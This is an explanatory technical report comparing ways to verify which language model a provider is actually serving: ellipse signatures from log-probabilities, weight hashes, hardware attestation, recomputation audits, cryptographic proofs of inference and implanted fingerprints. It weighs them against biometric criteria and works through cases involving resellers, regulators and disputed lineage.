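Here *γ* is a list of learned scaling factors, *β* is a learned shift, *W* is a large matrix, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number. These operations stretch, rotate and move the sphere into an ellipse (strictly, a high-dimensional ellipsoid). All the model's scores lie on this ellipse, whatever the prompt. Another model has different learned numbers and therefore a different ellipse.

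For example, a verifier could use this to check an invented model with two dimensions, whose last layer triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The layer turns the normalised state (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, into (1.8, 0.8). A verifier who knows the layer can undo it, recover (0.6, 0.8) and confirm that the length is 1. A second model that doubles both numbers would turn the same state into (1.2, 1.6). Undoing the first model's layer then gives (0.4, 1.6), whose length is about 1.65. This is 0.65 too long, so the output is not on the first model's ellipse.

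Services return log-probabilities instead of scores, but at any one step the two differ only by a constant that is the same for every token. The verifier removes it by subtracting the average from the log-probabilities, and adjusts *W* in the same way. If *ℓ* is the centred list of log-probabilities and *M* is the centred matrix, then:

distance = | ‖(*M*⁺*ℓ* − *β*) / *γ*‖ − 1 |

*M*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *M*, a matrix that undoes it, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the list inside. A distance of 0 means the output lies on the ellipse. The verifier needs the numbers in the last layers, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. Enrolment therefore covers questions nobody has thought of yet, and the log-probabilities of a single token are enough for a check.

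Finlayson and colleagues tested four open models: Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT oss. Each model's outputs were closer to its own ellipse than to any other by several orders of magnitude. The signature also cleanly separated the second-to-last checkpoint of Olmo 2 from the final one. Few signals in the earlier sections separate such similar models so well.

But the signature identifies only the last layers. Hosts generally don't quantise the final matrix, so Finlayson and colleagues expect a quantised copy to keep its ellipse. By the same logic, fine-tuning that changed only earlier layers would leave the ellipse unchanged. The distance can therefore be near 0 even when the model has changed in ways a safety auditor would want to know about.

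#### The cost of working out an ellipse

If a developer keeps the weights secret, an outsider must work out the ellipse from the model's answers to produce outputs that lie on it. An ellipse in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknowns, and each output supplies one equation, so a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million outputs. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at 2025 prices, collecting enough outputs would cost more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

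Solving the resulting *n* equations by standard methods takes time proportional to *n*³. Here *n* is about *d*²/2, so the time grows with *d*⁶, and doubling the hidden dimension makes the calculation 64 times as long. Finlayson and colleagues timed it for dimensions from 8 to 256 on 64 processors and extrapolated to thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, though they warn against taking such a long extrapolation too seriously.

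The signature is called "forgery-resistant" rather than "unforgeable" because nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Faster ways of solving equations could lower the exponent from 6 towards 4, and somebody might find a way to produce valid outputs without recovering the whole ellipse. Good cryptography is a much stronger barrier because the difficulty of forgery grows exponentially with the size of the key, not as a sixth power.

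#### Who the signature protects against

The ellipse works like a secret key that the developer shares with the verifier, and anyone who holds the key can also produce outputs that pass the check. Publishing a model's weights reveals its ellipse, so the signature gives no protection for open-weight models. It gives little protection against a closed model's own developer, who has the key. It is most useful against an outsider, such as a reseller who claims to offer a closed model but has no access to it.

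That reseller would have to return far more log-probabilities at each position than the 20 that OpenAI allows. Each list is also evidence only for its own step, so a reply could be fake even if every step in it is genuine. Finlayson and colleagues suggest keeping a record of everything the model has produced, or using another model to test whether the steps belong together. They acknowledge that keeping the record would be expensive for a large service.

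### Evidence that doesn't rely on recognising outputs

All the signals above identify a model by its outputs. A cooperative provider can offer stronger evidence about the weights or the computation.

| Evidence | What it shows | What the customer must trust | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | A file is identical to the registered one | Whoever calculated the hash | One pass over the file at loading |
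| Hardware attestation | A protected machine loaded particular software and weights | The chip maker, and the hardware's resistance to tampering | About 1–7% when well configured |
| Recomputed samples | The sampled replies are ones the model would give | An auditor with the weights and the full prompts | Little or none for the provider, about one more run per sample for the auditor |
| Cryptographic proof | The reply follows from weights that the provider committed to | The cryptography, and whoever vouches for the committed weights | About 41–95 times ordinary use |

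#### Hashes and attestation

A provider could look up the right hash in a registry and report it without running the model file, so a hash is useful only if the customer can trust the program that calculated it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) speeds up the calculation by moving it to the graphics processor that runs the model, but leaves hardware attestation of the result to newer Intel equipment.

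Attestation starts when a server boots in a protected mode, in which the hardware encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models on such machines, points out that this measurement doesn't cover weights loaded afterwards. A complete check therefore has several steps:

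1. The server's software is public, so the customer can see that it hashes the weights correctly.
2. The hardware signs a measurement of this software.
3. The software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence.
4. The customer checks the signature, compares the software with the published version, and compares the hash with the one for the expected model.
5. The customer encrypts the request so that only the attested machine can read it. Otherwise, a different machine could be the one that answers.

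*Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that the customer believes the hash because they have verified the program that produced it. The paper also offers a solution to the registry problem, where an authority signs a hash without seeing the weights. An auditor's program runs a safety benchmark inside a protected machine, which certifies the score together with the hash. Customers can then learn that an endpoint is running the file that received that score, while the weights stay secret.

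The slowdown from running a model in the chip's protected mode is now small. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts it below 7% for most language-model requests on Nvidia's Hopper chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured about 1–3% on the newer B200 chips with well-configured software. With standard software the slowdown was 30–40%, mainly because the software sent the chip many small commands and the protected mode makes each one slower. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and didn't test whether the protection holds. In *EnclaveX* (2026), obtaining and checking the signed evidence took about 1.2 seconds, and a customer can do this once and then send many requests.

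Attestation still requires the customer to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware and the hardware's resistance to tampering. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the protection Nvidia declares for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters because the provider under suspicion has physical access to the chip.

#### Recomputing samples

An auditor who holds the weights can rerun some of the provider's prompts and compare the replies. Even an honest provider's replies rarely match perfectly, because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the token the model picks. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which the auditor uses the provider's random seed, so both sides sample with the same random numbers. More than 98% of tokens then match,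 and the provider does no extra work.

The provider can also keep a compact record of the model's internal activations for the auditor to compare. *TOPLOC* reduces this record from 262 kilobytes to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Checking a reply is much faster than generating it, because a model generates one token at a time but can process a finished reply all at once.

The auditor doesn't have to repeat everything. If a provider substitutes a share *q* of its replies and the auditor recomputes *k* replies chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one substitution is:

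1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a provider substitutes 1% of its replies, an auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen replies has a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. This is far better than text-based checks do at such low rates, but it requires the provider to commit to its records before it learns which replies the auditor will pick. CommitLLM, a protocol from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, uses this commit-and-audit approach for open-weight models.

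Recomputation is harder for closed models because, as Song points out, customers never have the weights, the full prompt with its hidden instructions, or the random seed. One way round this is to recompute on trusted hardware. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) cites AFTUNE, which rechecks sampled blocks of a proprietary model's computation inside a protected machine. The provider doesn't have to give the weights to an auditor, but the customer has to trust the chip maker again.

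#### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check a computation without repeating it or trusting the hardware. A simple check on matrix multiplication shows how random challenges make this possible. Suppose a provider says that it multiplied (1, 1) by the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and got (4, 6). The customer picks two random numbers, say 2 and 5. Multiplying the matrix by (2, 5) gives (12, 26), and multiplying (1, 1) by that result gives 12 + 26 = 38. The provider's answer also gives 4 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 38, so it passes. An answer of (5, 6) would have given 40 and failed.

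A wrong answer can pass only if the random numbers cancel the error, which is very unlikely when the customer draws them from a large range. For big matrices, this check takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. According to *From Models to Services*, an early system called Slalom used it to let a small protected processor check the work of a fast unprotected one.

A proof of inference extends the idea to the whole model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights, and also commits to the intermediate results for each reply. It then answers random challenges to show that all of these satisfy the equations that define the model. The provider can generate the challenges itself by hashing its commitments, because it can't know the hash until it has committed. Like fresh questions, the challenges keep the provider from preparing answers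 in advance, but they test the model's arithmetic rather than its typical behavior. In a zero-knowledge proof, the customer learns only that the equations hold, so the weights stay secret.

These proofs used to be much slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, November 2026) reports a time of 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B on a single graphics processor, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core.

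Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve does hide the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, and each proof is about 19 megabytes.

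Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof by default covers only one token, the model's most likely next token after a stretch of text. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. Neither confirms that the provider made its random choices fairly, whereas Sable's proofs cover every token of the reply and the random choices.

Both systems' proofs cover a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary arithmetic is hard to express in exact equations. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the usual 16-bit model at only 86.3% of positions, although two Qwen3 models' scores on two standard benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Song objects that an honest provider running the ordinary model might be unable to produce a proof, which in biometric terms would be a false nonmatch.

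Song's own design works with ordinary arithmetic by proving random samples of the computation and tolerating small rounding differences. Its default guarantee applies only if at least half the computation or half the tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, so the proof takes about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also lets the provider adjust how much of the computation to prove, and applies this to models with up to 70 billion parameters.

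Weaker guarantees can require very little extra computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds only 0.97% to the provider's work but doesn't prove that the whole computation was correct. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a run of Llama 2 7B takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds for a full proof. Demanding full proofs for only a few replies also reduces the work. If a proof takes 50 times as much computation as the reply itself, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 5% to a provider's computation, and the sampling formula would apply as before.

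Even a perfect proof doesn't solve the problem of enrolment. It shows that a reply came from the committed weights, but not that those weights belong to the model the provider names. A provider could commit to a cheap model from the start and still give a valid proof for every reply. When Sable is used with an open-weight model, anyone can recalculate the commitment from the published file. For a closed model, an auditor has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model that passed the tests.

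### False claims of ownership

Someone can also cheat in the opposite direction, by claiming to own a model that somebody else made. The claimant might hope to collect licence fees or to get a competitor's service shut down.

Resemblance between models is poor evidence of ownership because it is usually symmetric. TokenPrint gives the same score whether it compares model A with model B or B with A, so a high score can't show which developer copied the other. A hash in a dated public log shows that somebody had the file by that date, but a thief could register the hash first. Private records from training would be more convincing. SeedPrints matched trained models to their own random starting weights, which the real developer may have kept and a copier would normally not have seen.

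A claimant could falsely claim an implanted fingerprint by choosing the test after seeing the model's answers. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna always chose the giraffe when Yan and colleagues asked it to pick an African animal from their list, so anyone who knew this could claim that "giraffe" was their secret mark. A claimant should therefore deposit a hash of the secret prompts and expected replies with a neutral party before the disputed model appears, and an examiner should try the same prompts on unrelated models. If each of ten replies independently has a 1% chance of appearing by accident, the chance of all ten appearing is 10<sup>−20</sup>.

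Selective reporting can also produce a false claim. SeedPrints wrongly identifies about 1% of unrelated models as copies, so a developer who compared a model with 100 unrelated ones could expect one false match and could report only that match. Anyone judging the claim would need to know about the other 99 comparisons.

Finlayson and colleagues warn that an outsider can make one model pass for another by copying over the other's linear signature, an older signal related to the ellipse. The ellipse of a closed model is much harder to copy. Finlayson and colleagues also imagine a user who sues a provider over a harmful answer that the provider denies generating. If the law had required the provider to deposit its ellipse with a trusted third party, that party could test the log-probabilities and say who was probably right. Both sides would have to trust the third party completely, because whoever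 holds the ellipse could also have forged the evidence.

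## Using the criteria to choose a signal for a particular claim

The best signal depends on the claim, who is checking it and what that person can measure. A deposited ellipse might help a court decide who produced a harmful answer, but a customer whose reseller returns only text cannot use it. Jain and colleagues compared biometric traits in a single table, and the same format works for models.

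### Six signals in one table

The ratings below are a fresh judgement based on the published results, and a reader could reasonably dispute several of them.

The uniqueness ratings concern close relatives, and the measurability ratings concern what an outsider can collect. A high rating for circumvention means the check is easy to fool.

| Signal | Universality | Uniqueness | Permanence | Measurability | Performance | Acceptability | Circumvention |
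|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | high | low | low | high | low | high | high |
| Output patterns | high | medium | medium | high | medium | high | medium |
| Ellipse signature | high | high | medium | low | high | low | low |
| Weight-based lineage test | high | low | high | low | high | low | medium |
| Implanted fingerprint | low | medium | medium | high | medium | medium | medium |
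| Attested weight hash | high | high | low | low | high | medium | low |

Any chat model will answer a question about its name, anyone can ask, and few providers would object. But related models often give the same name, and a new release or system prompt can change the answer. Performance is low, with only 8% of the answers in one trial naming the exact model. A provider can also fake the answer with one line in the system prompt.

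Almost every chat model also gives certain answers more often than others, and a tester can collect these with innocent-looking questions. Uniqueness is medium because most errors confuse models from the same developer. Permanence is medium because changing the temperature can change the answers considerably. Performance is at most medium because the one-word test has an equal error rate of 7.3%. A provider that recognises the test questions can send them to the model it claims to deploy, although using new questions makes this harder.

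Almost every current language model has an ellipse, and the ellipse distinguished even two neighbouring checkpoints of Olmo 2. Performance is high because the log-probabilities of one token are enough, though Finlayson and colleagues tested only a few models. Permanence is medium. A constant change of temperature moves every output the same distance off the ellipse, so a verifier can still recognise the model, but changing the final layers erases the signature. The verifier needs log-probabilities for thousands of tokens, and in 2025 Finlayson and colleagues knew of only one major commercial provider, OpenAI, that offered any. Acceptability is low because the developer has to share its final layers with the verifier. Circumvention is rated low only on the condition that the weights are secret. The rating should be high for an open-weight model, since anyone can produce outputs that pass.

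The lineage test in the table, such as SeedPrints, looks for traces of a model's random starting weights. Every trained model began with such weights, and the trace survived 500 billion tokens of further training. Uniqueness is low by design, because all descendants of one set of starting weights should match. Performance is high because true descendants outscored unrelated models about 99% of the time. The tester needs both sets of weights, which the owner of a closed model has good reason to withhold. Ordinary retraining rarely hides the trace, but a suspect could hand over the wrong file.

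Implanted fingerprints exist only in models that somebody has marked. Uniqueness is medium because a developer can give each release its own mark, but fine-tuned copies inherit it. Permanence is medium because some marks disappear when a host removes half the weights, while others survive. Measurability is high for anyone who knows the secret, because they can check for the mark using text alone. Performance is medium because the best results come from small models. Acceptability is medium because the developer has to retrain the model and may make it slightly worse. Hosts can filter out secret prompts that look odd, but those written as ordinary questions are harder to spot.

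Every weights file has a hash, and changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash. That explains the high ratings for universality and uniqueness and the low one for permanence. Measurability is low because only the provider can install the hardware and pass on the signed evidence. The comparison is exact and the slowdown is small. The weights stay secret, but the provider has to let customers inspect its server software, so acceptability is medium. Faking the evidence requires defeating the hardware's protection, which is difficult even for the machine's owner.

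### Three cases

#### A customer checking a reseller

A customer buys cheap access to an open-weight model and wants to know whether the reseller is running that model. The customer can only send requests, which rules out a lineage test. The ellipse fails because few resellers return enough log-probabilities and because anyone can forge it using the published weights. An implanted fingerprint would help only if the model's developer had added one and shared the secret, and even then it might not distinguish the model from a fine-tuned copy.

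That leaves output patterns, which work unusually well for open-weight models. The customer can run the published file, or pay somebody to run it, to make a trusted reference at the settings the reseller advertises. They can also write new questions and enrol the most likely substitutes. If the reseller offers attestation, the hash is even better, because anyone can calculate the expected value from the published file.

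The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For a cash machine, Jain and colleagues estimate that a false match costs several hundred dollars, and they warn that too many false nonmatches may drive away a valued customer. A false alarm does little harm to a customer who can change resellers in an afternoon, so they can set a strict threshold as long as they don't accuse the reseller of fraud.

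#### A regulator checking the model it tested

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed US agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing AI models before release. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The section on the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, and the order does not mention any later check that the model on sale is the one the government tested.

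The framework might include such a check, but outsiders can't tell. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), reported that the White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers as an open question.

The regulator's claim is that the public is using the same weights as the testers did, usually in the same configuration. A hash suits this claim because of its low permanence: it changes whenever the weights do, whereas a retrained model would still pass a lineage test. During the 30 days, an examiner could calculate the hash of the model file being tested. After release, the provider could attest to the same hash at the public endpoint. If the attested software also fixes the system prompt and filters, the evidence would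 cover those too.

This plan depends on what access the developer gives. The order promises protection for intellectual property and doesn't say that the government will receive the weights. If the developer offers only an endpoint, the examiner has nothing to hash. The examiner could instead enrol border inputs, the prompts on which a tiny change in the weights flips the answer, and repeat them on the public service. A different answer would reveal a change but not its cause.

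A mismatch could also have an innocent explanation. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the developer might keep training the model before the general release. The regulator would at least learn that its test results belong to an earlier checkpoint.

Someone also has to vouch for the enrolment. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. These centres could presumably record the hashes too, but a voluntary framework can't force a developer to attest to them afterwards.

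#### A developer looking for a descendant

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama3-V, a model released in 2024, was derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, and that its team withdrew it after public scrutiny. A developer who suspects that a model was derived from their own wants to verify lineage, so they need a signal that survives whatever training the other team did.

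The hash and the ellipse are two of the most accurate signals in the table, but they are useless for identifying a model's retrained descendants. A hash fails at the first training step, and the ellipse fails once training changes the final layers. If the suspect's weights are public, a lineage test is the obvious choice. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* concluded in 2024 that comparing weights directly was not feasible, but that conclusion is out of date, at least for some tests, because SeedPrints has since worked even on heavily retrained descendants.

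If the suspect offers its model only as a service, the developer needs a fingerprint that it implanted before releasing its own model. Without one, the developer has to rely on similarities between the two models' outputs. Shared training data can also cause these similarities, so they are a reason to investigate further, perhaps by asking a court for access to the suspect model's weights.

An implanted fingerprint's measurability can fall from high to low without any change to the model's weights. Xu and colleagues describe products in which one AI agent rewrites the user's request, the suspect model works on it, and a second agent writes the final reply. The first agent may remove the secret prompt, and the second may leave out the telltale answer.

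### Why the ratings can't be added up

It is tempting to turn the table into a score. Suppose each favourable rating earns three points, each medium two and each unfavourable one, with low circumvention counting as favourable. The totals are:

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Output patterns | 17 |
| Ellipse signature | 16 |
| Attested weight hash | 16 |
| Weight-based lineage test | 14 |
| Implanted fingerprint | 14 |
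| Self-report | 13 |

Output patterns would score highest in all three cases, but they are the first choice only for the reseller's customer. The model's own statement of its name, which is usually not exact, would score one point below a lineage test that could confirm or refute the developer's suspicion.

A signal can be strong in one respect and still be unsuitable for a particular claim, and the same is true of biometric traits. Jain and colleagues report a claim that the retina is the most secure trait, because its blood vessels are hard to change or copy. But the person has to look into an eyepiece and focus on a spot, so the retina is unsuitable for spotting an unwilling traveller in a crowd, however secure it is. The tester should first state the claim and discard every signal that lacks a property the claim requires, and only then compare the remaining signals on cost, accuracy and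 convenience.

### Criteria from the fingerprinting field

Researchers who fingerprint models have drawn up their own lists. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* sets six criteria for implanted fingerprints:

- Harmlessness: the fingerprint must not compromise the model's performance.
- Effectiveness: the marked model gives the right reply before release.
- Persistence: it still gives that reply after fine-tuning.
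- Efficiency: adding the fingerprint takes little training.
- Reliability: a developer can't easily use the method to claim somebody else's model.
- Robustness: prompts similar to the secret one don't trigger the reply, and the fingerprint survives adapters and other cheap forms of fine-tuning.

Xu and colleagues survey a wider range of methods and use five criteria. Harmlessness means much the same as before, and effectiveness means a tester can reliably extract and verify the fingerprint. Robustness means the fingerprint survives changes to the model, the prompts and the sampling settings. Stealthiness means others can't easily detect the fingerprint in order to remove or suppress it. Reliability means unrelated models don't produce a similar signal and ordinary use doesn't trigger it.

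Finlayson and colleagues compare methods on four properties. A signal should occur naturally, resist forgery and be self-contained, so that a verifier needs neither the prompt nor the full weights. It should also be compact and redundant, meaning that every generation step carries it. The table below matches all three lists to the biometric one. The matching is approximate and, like the ratings, is a matter of judgement.

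| Biometric criterion | *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* | Xu and colleagues | Finlayson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | none | none | naturally occurring |
| Uniqueness | robustness (similar prompts) | reliability | none |
| Permanence | persistence, robustness (adapters) | robustness | none |
| Measurability | none | effectiveness | self-contained |
| Performance | effectiveness, efficiency | effectiveness | compact and redundant |
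| Acceptability | none | none | none |
| Circumvention | robustness (guessing the prompt) | stealthiness, robustness | forgery-resistant |
| No counterpart | harmlessness, reliability | harmlessness | none |

In the first list, "reliability" means protecting other developers from a false claim, but in the second it is close to uniqueness. Comparing two methods by their "reliability" therefore requires checking which definition each paper used.

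No list includes acceptability, and the two fingerprinting lists also omit universality. These omissions make sense for a developer protecting its own model, because it needs nobody's permission to mark the model and doesn't care whether other models have a mark. A regulator who used either fingerprinting list would miss two of the criteria that matter most for regulation.

Xu and colleagues also use a measure of fingerprints that corresponds to the biometric error rates. For methods that use secret prompts, the fingerprint success rate is the share of prompts that produce the intended reply. If eight of ten prompts work on a marked model, the false nonmatch rate per prompt is 20%. The success rate on an unrelated model is the false match rate per prompt. False matches can be a problem for prompts that a computer finds by trial and error, because researchers often use an algorithm originally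 built to find jailbreaks that work on many models.

Lists of criteria written for a new method may also favour it. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports that its method satisfies all six of its criteria, but the method did much worse in later tests. The ellipse is the only method that gets a clear yes on all four of Finlayson and colleagues' properties. They are more cautious, and don't call it a fingerprint, because it lacks robustness and stealthiness. They also say that no method is better simply because its properties differ. The biometric list at least predates all these methods, so nobody chose its criteria to make one of them look good.

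In their survey *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call passwords, fingerprints, face recognition and other ways of identifying people "not applicable" to language models because nobody can use them directly on a model or its text. They turn to watermarks instead.

Biometric methods don't work on a model, which has no body to measure, but the criteria can still apply. Wang and colleagues say in their survey that identity recognition has to achieve distinguishability, unforgeability and traceability. Distinguishability is close to the criterion of uniqueness, and unforgeability is close to circumvention. Watermarks, the survey's solution, do badly on universality, so they would not help a customer whose reseller runs an unmarked model.

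### What the seven criteria leave out

Traceability has no clear place among the biometric criteria. Comparing the lists with the three cases shows four omissions altogether.

#### Harm to the model

Implanting a fingerprint changes the model, unlike scanning a finger, which leaves the finger as it was. Jain and colleagues say that a biometric system should be harmless to its users, but they don't include this in the seven criteria. Harm to a model can be easy to miss in an average score. In one test in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, marking the model Amber raised its average score on a set of standard tasks from 48.7 to 49.2, but its score on one set of science questions fell from 89.3 to 84.5. A developer should therefore check separate abilities as well as the average, and Xu and colleagues recommend also checking the quality of ordinary text.

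#### False claims of ownership

Circumvention concerns a suspect who fools the check. It doesn't cover a claimant who misuses the check against an innocent developer.

This could happen with one version of the instructional fingerprint, in which the secret prompt works only when the developer's small private adapter is attached to part of the suspect model. A dishonest developer could train a new adapter on a rival's model until the prompt worked there too, then blame any remaining differences on the rival's fine-tuning. As with other implanted fingerprints, the safeguard is to deposit the secrets (here, the prompts and the adapter) with a neutral party in advance. But *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* says that setting up a fair third party may be harder than the verification itself, and a leak could expose the secrets.

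#### A link to each answer

High ratings on all seven criteria don't show that the identified model wrote any particular answer, because a provider can pass a check and then serve a different model. This is less of a problem for an iris scan at a gate, where the person who passes the scan is usually the person who then walks through.

Attestation, a cryptographic proof or, where a provider returns enough log-probabilities, the ellipse can help to supply this link.

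Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipse with a message authentication code, a standard cryptographic tool. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender uses the key and the message to calculate a short tag, then sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message if the tags match. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a real message authentication code gives stronger guarantees, but the provider has to add it to the service. A tag also shows only that somebody with the key sent the text, so a provider could attach a valid tag to a cheap model's answer.

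#### Replacing a compromised signal

Jain's list has no criterion for whether a stolen trait can be replaced, although people can't change a fingerprint the way they change a password. With models, this depends on the signal. If a provider learns an auditor's questions, the auditor can write new ones and run them on the trusted copy. If somebody leaks the secret prompt of an implanted fingerprint, the developer can train a new fingerprint into the next release, but the copies already in circulation keep the old one.

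The instructional method uses ten secret prompts, partly in case fine-tuning erases some. Each check reveals at least one to the host, so a host that keeps logs could eventually collect them all. An ellipse is harder to replace because it normally comes from training, although Finlayson and colleagues note that a developer could choose a random one instead. Nobody can replace the random weights an existing model started from.

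### Combining signals

Biometric systems often compensate for a weak trait by adding another. Jain and colleagues estimate that up to 4% of people may have fingerprint ridges too poor for the scanners of the time to read, and a system that also accepts faces can enrol most of those people. Combining traits can also reduce errors, depending on the rule used.

Suppose an auditor has two checks, each with a false match rate of 10% and a false nonmatch rate of 5%, and that their errors are independent:

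| Rule | False match rate | False nonmatch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Use one check | 10% | 5% |
| Accept only if both checks pass | 10% × 10% = 1% | 1 − 95% × 95% = 9.75% |
| Accept if either check passes | 1 − 90% × 90% = 19% | 5% × 5% = 0.25% |

Neither the second rule nor the third reduces both errors, so a regulator who fears missing a substitution would prefer the second, and a marketplace that wants to avoid accusing honest hosts might prefer the third.

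The auditor can often do better by combining the scores before deciding. If each check has a threshold of 85 and an endpoint scores 84 and 99, requiring it to pass both checks rejects it. Its average score is 91.5, which is above the threshold. Jain and colleagues expect combining earlier to work better in general, because an "accept" or "reject" discards most of the information.

Combining two signals helps more when they are independent. Jain and colleagues expect a large improvement from combining a face and a fingerprint, or prints from two different fingers, but a smaller one from combining two images of the same finger. Two tests of a model's text may be more like two images of one finger, since both depend on the same weights. A smaller model from the same family that tends to pick the same numbers as the original may also tend to pick the same cities.

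If a substitute that passes the first check has a 60% chance of passing the second, the false match rate when both must pass is 10% × 60% = 6%, compared with 1% for independent checks. If honest endpoints that fail the first check also have a 60% chance of failing the second, both checks reject 3% of them, and at least one rejects 5% + 5% − 3% = 7%. Adding the second check therefore lowers the false match rate from 10% to 6% but raises the share of honest endpoints rejected from 5% to 7%.

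Two signals should work better together if they fail for different reasons. An attested hash doesn't depend on which cities a model tends to choose, and an output test might detect a changed system prompt that the hash misses. But a provider that prepares for the audit can make the tests' errors correlated in a way that trials on honestly deployed models wouldn't reveal. If it sends all the auditor's requests to the genuine model, every test of the output text will pass, however different the tests are.

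Checks can also run one after another, which saves money. Jain and colleagues imagine an airport with 200,000 travellers a day and a watch list of 100 criminals. A fingerprint system with a false match rate of 0.001% per comparison would produce about 200 false alarms a day. Five officers could examine those alarms, while checking every traveller by hand would take 100. A marketplace could screen all its endpoints with a cheap text check, then compare token counts or demand attestation only for those that fail.

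### Is it only a checklist?

A critic could fairly object that the seven criteria are a checklist with subjective ratings and no weighting. Two experts could disagree about half the cells in the table of signals. Some ratings also reverse depending on the case, as the ellipse's circumvention rating does when a developer publishes the model's weights. Low permanence can likewise be a fault or an advantage, depending on the case.

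Where error rates are known, a calculation of costs is better than a table of highs and lows. If *b* is the share of endpoints with a substituted model, the average cost of errors per endpoint is:

cost = *b* × false match rate × cost of a missed substitution + (1 − *b*) × false nonmatch rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose 10% of endpoints are substituted, both error rates are 7.3%, a missed substitution costs a customer $1,000 and a false alarm costs $100. The average cost per endpoint is $7.30 + $6.57 = $13.87, before paying for the check. Trusting every endpoint would cost $100 on average, so the check is worth buying. But if every dishonest provider has prepared well enough to pass, the false match rate is 100% and the average cost rises to $106.57, which is more than the cost of not checking.

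The formula weights the errors properly, but its result depends on a false match rate that nobody can measure for a provider who hasn't yet tried to cheat. It also doesn't account for whether the customer can collect the signal or whether the signal is relevant to the claim. The checklist helps find those problems before anybody uses the formula.

Working through the criteria can also reveal questions that researchers haven't asked. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* compared its method with two earlier ones in a table, and left the cells for false ownership claims blank for both because neither earlier paper had explored the problem. Similarly, asking about permanence in the regulator's case shows that the regulator has to decide whether a fine-tuned version counts as the model it tested, which Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify.

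These examples suggest that the list helps people notice gaps, but no study seems to have tested whether it helps them choose better signals.
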